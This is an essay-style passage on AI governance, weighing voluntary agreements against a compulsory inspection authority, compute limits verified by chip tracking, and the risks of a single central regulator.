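A voluntary agreement can't bind a lab that refuses to join, and that lab may matter most when safety is a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends on the least careful lab. If nine labs accept audits and the tenth refuses, better audits at the nine won't reveal what the tenth is doing. An authority with legal power could inspect all ten and stop a dangerous project before it harmed anyone. Careful labs would also have less to fear from competition, because inspections would delay their rivals too.

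This argument holds even if everyone at the labs means well. Ten companies could each conclude that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. They might all welcome a rule that none of them could adopt alone, much as many DNA suppliers have asked governments to make screening compulsory.

But no national authority covers every lab. One proposal is an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz noted that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If so, a fixed limit on computing power would permit more capable models every year, and the authority enforcing the limit would have to keep lowering it.

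A central authority can also cause everyone to fail at the same time. If it had adopted perplexity as its only measure, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3 at every lab, and no competitor using a different measure would have been free to disagree. A government could also use the authority's power to stop projects for political ends, which is a serious objection when the same government buys AI for its armed forces.

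Mengesha considers a uniform global system unrealistic for now and recommends starting with national registries or agreements between a few countries and labs, using procedures compatible enough to be combined later. This case for accepting an imperfect arrangement now is persuasive for accidents, because each lab that improves lowers the total risk. It is less persuasive for theft or deliberate misuse, because an attacker can look for a lab outside the agreement.

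The argument for compulsion is therefore strongest for inspecting how labs contain their most dangerous models and for stopping work when containment fails. An authority with those powers could leave finding flaws and writing tests to the researchers and companies already doing that work, and send its own inspectors to the labs that refuse to let anyone else in.
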